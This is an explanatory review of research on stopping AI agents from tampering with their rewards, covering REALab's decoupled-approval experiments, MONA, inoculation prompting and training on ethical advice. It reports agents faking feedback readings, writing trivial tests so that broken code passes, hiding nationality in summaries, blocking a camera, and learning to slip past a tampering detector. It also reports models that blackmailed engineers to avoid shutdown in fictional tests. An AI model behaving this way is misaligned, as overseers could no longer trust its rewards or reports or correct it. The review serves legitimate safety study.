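Ordinary simulators deliver the reward directly to the learning algorithm, so an agent inside the simulation can't tamper with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulated world without such a channel. All feedback passes through "registers", objects that the agent can push, carry or throw. The usual register is a pair of blocks that stores a number as the distance between them along one axis. To send a reward of 3, the system places one block at the corresponding distance from where the other should be, and the agent then reads the actual distance between them.

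Moving one of the blocks falsifies a single reading, because the system puts that block back when it sends the next number, but moving the other falsifies every later reading as well. The designers compare this to the difference between affecting one rating and changing the rater's preferences.

In the main task, an agent walks around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The experimenters know both the number sent and the number read, so they can measure tampering exactly. They count an episode as tampering if the two numbers ever differ by more than 10.

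This measure can't distinguish deliberate tampering from accidentally bumping into a block. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each agent with a baseline and also looking at its true score.

### Rating one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used REALab to test a design that applies the idea of feedback about something else to actions. It relies on approval, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent can therefore maximise approval one step at a time. Each step of training goes as follows:

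1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It draws two actions independently from its policy, one to carry out and one to ask about.
3. It carries out the first action, which may disturb the feedback.
4. The supervisor rates the second action, and the agent reads the rating from the register.
5. The algorithm makes the second action more likely in proportion to that rating.

Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor values at 1, or tamper, which the supervisor values at 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next, and the agent currently does each half the time. The average ratings it reads are:

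| Action rated | Rating the action just taken | Rating a separate action |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Tamper | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Training with ordinary approval favours tampering over work by 10 to 1. Tampering still inflates the ratings under decoupled approval, but it raises the ratings for tampering and work by the same amount on average, so training favours work. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update under decoupled approval is the same as it would be with uncorrupted feedback.

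The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to a rating whichever action the agent has asked about. The paper describes this assumption as too strong for many real settings, since some actions may raise their own ratings. For example, if a chatbot convinced its rater that flattery is helpful, the rater would score flattery more highly even when asked about it separately.

They compared versions of decoupled approval with several other agents. One baseline received its true reward through a secure channel, although the blocks were still in the room. The table gives the main results once training had settled:

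| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as in step 5. With these methods, decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with a secure channel, 6 per cent. That agent had nothing to gain from moving blocks, so its tampering was probably mostly accidental.

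Much of the improvement came from switching from reward to approval, before decoupling was added. Among Q-learning agents, the switch cut tampering from 78 to 26 per cent, and decoupling cut it further to 12. The approval agents gathered apples until their route took them close to a register, and then used it, but they didn't seek registers out. This suggests that maximising one step at a time may be enough when tampering opportunities lie far from the honest route, but not when the route passes close to them.

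Decoupled Q-learning must correct for requesting feedback on some actions more often than others. Without this correction, tampering rose from 12 to 19 per cent, although the agent received the same kind of feedback. Developers therefore can't tell from an agent's reward alone whether it will have a reason to tamper.

To test a penalty for detected tampering, the researchers trained a neural network to recognise tampering, then tried it on a standard agent it hadn't seen before. It detected every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the network indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode if the indication was strong. The new agent learned to move the blocks more gradually, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off.

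Adding the same detector to the agent with a secure reward channel reduced its tampering from 6 to 2 per cent. This agent had no reason to evade the detector, which failed when an agent benefited from evading it.

The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so its approval was accurate and unlimited. Most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. No person could rate that many actions, and the researchers acknowledge that their method currently needs far too much feedback. A person rating an action that the agent didn't take also has to imagine its consequences.

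### Approving a plan before seeing the result

*MONA* takes the same idea of step-by-step approval into language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were concerned with cheating that takes more than one step, where an early action prepares the way for a later reward. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent at each step to maximise only

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

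The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Standard training adds the rewards from all later steps, so it reinforces an action that looks pointless if it leads to a high reward later. MONA reinforces such an action only if the overseer can see its value in advance.

They tested the method in three environments and gave MONA and standard training the same feedback:

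| Environment | Intended behaviour | What standard training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Write ten tests for a problem, then a program that solves it | Trivial tests, and programs that passed them without solving the problem |
| Loans | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries whose tone revealed the nationality |
| Boxes | Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | One box in front of the camera, then both into the hole |

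In the coding task, the agent writes tests that partly determine its own reward. A language model checks that each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the standard agent was repeating a single test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on tests it hadn't written.

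In the loan data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the standard agent scored more. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but neither agent incurred more than a negligible penalty. To check whether the standard agent was using nationality anyway, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. Judged against the original answers, the standard agent's decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA agent's decisions hardly changed.

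The box task is a clear case of input tampering. The agent earns 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the agent can only deliver a second box by blocking the camera. The reward for that box would offset the penalty for 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50. An agent that maximised reward over a long enough period learned to block the camera, and the fully myopic agent did not.

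In another run, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour. This matters because changing an agent's objective might not remove its old habits. But the agent was a small network on a 16-square grid, and a habit that a language model has learned across thousands of tasks could be much harder to remove.

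Farquhar and colleagues expected standard training to teach two agents in a simulated auction to collude by taking turns buying at a low price. The agents tried several ways of colluding, but none became stable. Even when cheating earns more reward, agents won't necessarily learn to cheat in a given training run.

### Where MONA fails, and what it costs

MONA requires the overseer to judge an action before its results are known. In one experiment, approval instead depended on the loan decision that a second, fixed model made from the summary. Because the feedback now reflected an outcome, the agent again had a reason to cheat, and it learned to convey nationality to that model. A prediction market could cause the same problem. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

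The method also doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the coding task, an agent could still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Flattery also remains possible, since it can win approval in a single reply. A MONA agent can't gain from preparing a hack that would bring reward later, but the paper's causal analysis shows that it can still gain by influencing the current approval, for instance by making a rater think that an action will turn out well.

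Developers can make each step small enough for the overseer to judge. But a step size that is harmless for a weak agent may be dangerous for a stronger one, and Farquhar and colleagues say the right size is uncertain for highly capable systems.

The main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. The paper gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Such a move would be hard to learn under MONA. The paper proves that MONA would lose nothing if the overseer's foresight were perfect. In the box task, the agent coped with some errors in the overseer's judgement, but as those errors grew it needed to optimise over a longer period, which gave it more opportunity to learn the hack.

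For this reason, they advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA and recommended better monitoring first. They published code for the box task but used proprietary methods to train the language models, so outsiders can't exactly repeat the two language-model experiments.

### Changing what a model learns from cheating

Decoupled approval and MONA try to stop training from reinforcing tampering. Inoculation prompting instead tries to limit what the model learns when some training data contain bad behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) changes the training prompts to ask explicitly for that behaviour. For example, if the data include programs that work only on the known test cases, the prompt requests such a program. After training, developers use the model with ordinary prompts.

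A plausible explanation is that a model asked to cheat may learn only to follow instructions, rather than to cheat in general, as it might if it cheated unasked. Asking for the cheating could also limit side effects, since other experiments have found that training on harmless reward hacks can lead to wider misbehaviour.

In all four settings Wichers and colleagues tested, the method reduced how much of the unwanted behaviour the model learned, without a substantial loss of the abilities they wanted to teach. Prompts that were better at producing the behaviour before training also tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it, so developers can use this to choose a prompt before training. The experiments used supervised training, where the model imitates examples. In reinforcement learning, cheating would still earn reward, so training would still encourage the model to find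 new ways to cheat.

Later work suggests that some of the bad behaviour may be hidden rather than absent. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The instruction reduced the wider misbehaviour that such training usually causes, at least on standard tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and tested the model under various system prompts, which are a developer's background instructions to a model. The misbehaviour reappeared under several, including a benign one that only asked the model to respond to a post's tone and context.

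A developer who tested only with ordinary prompts could therefore overestimate the protection. The result concerns insecure code and one extreme inoculation prompt, so it doesn't show that milder prompts about test cases fail the same way.

### Training a model to behave well

Developers can also try to give a model a general disposition to act well, which might stop it from tampering even when tampering would earn more reward. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour in the fictional test fell to about zero, even though this training included no dilemmas that the models faced themselves.

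Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that 3 million tokens of advice helped as much as 85 million tokens that imitated the test scenarios. It also reports that blackmail fell from 22 to 3 per cent when the training answers included ethical reasoning, but only to 15 per cent when they didn't.

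None of this measures reward tampering. An agent that refuses to blackmail an engineer may still see no harm in editing a test file, especially if training rewarded it for that. The agent that left the message board at OpenAI shows that a disposition can hold when cheating is possible, although most agents on the board joined the attack.

### What the agents could still do, and the price of stopping them

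The defences differ in how directly anyone has tested them against tampering:

| Defence | What the agent could still do | What it did | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback about other states | Enter states with false rewards | In theory, learns the true rewards if few states are corrupt | Reports from safe states, or from many others |
| Decoupled approval | Move the blocks that carry its feedback | Tampered in 6 or 12% of episodes, against 78% for a standard agent | 7 or 20% of the score with a secure channel, and accurate approval at every step |
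| MONA | Write trivial tests, hint at nationality, block the camera | Learned none of these | Good strategies that the overseer can't recognise |
| Inoculation prompting | Cheat during and after training | Cheated less under ordinary prompts | Little ability, but possible misbehaviour under other prompts |
| Training on ethical advice | Blackmail in fictional dilemmas | Almost never did so | About 3 million tokens of extra training data |

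Decoupled approval has the best evidence on tampering itself, because the standard agent tampered in the same room and the experimenters could measure every false reading. MONA has the best evidence with language models, though only in two-step episodes. The experiments in the last two rows concern dispositions and leave any reward for tampering in place.

The test settings also made the problem easier. In REALab, an agent can collect every apple without knowing that the registers exist. Kumar and colleagues sometimes had to move the registers closer to the apples because agents weren't discovering how to tamper. A chatbot can't avoid its rater in this way, because even honest work brings it close to an opportunity to tamper. The approval agents without decoupling tampered in that situation.

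The overseers were also unusually good. In REALab and the box task, approval came from a system that could already do the task properly, which removes the main difficulty of supervising an agent that knows more than its overseer. None of these agents had acquired an interest in graders from earlier training, as the late copy of o3 might have. Uesato and colleagues leave open how their result would change once a model generalises beyond the situations in which it received feedback.

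Kumar and colleagues therefore treat REALab as a test that a design can fail but not conclusively pass, because the real world offers many more ways to tamper than a room with a few blocks. By that standard, the detector's failure is the result that carries over best. The detector had a perfect record against an agent that wasn't trying to evade it, but with further training the agent got past it.
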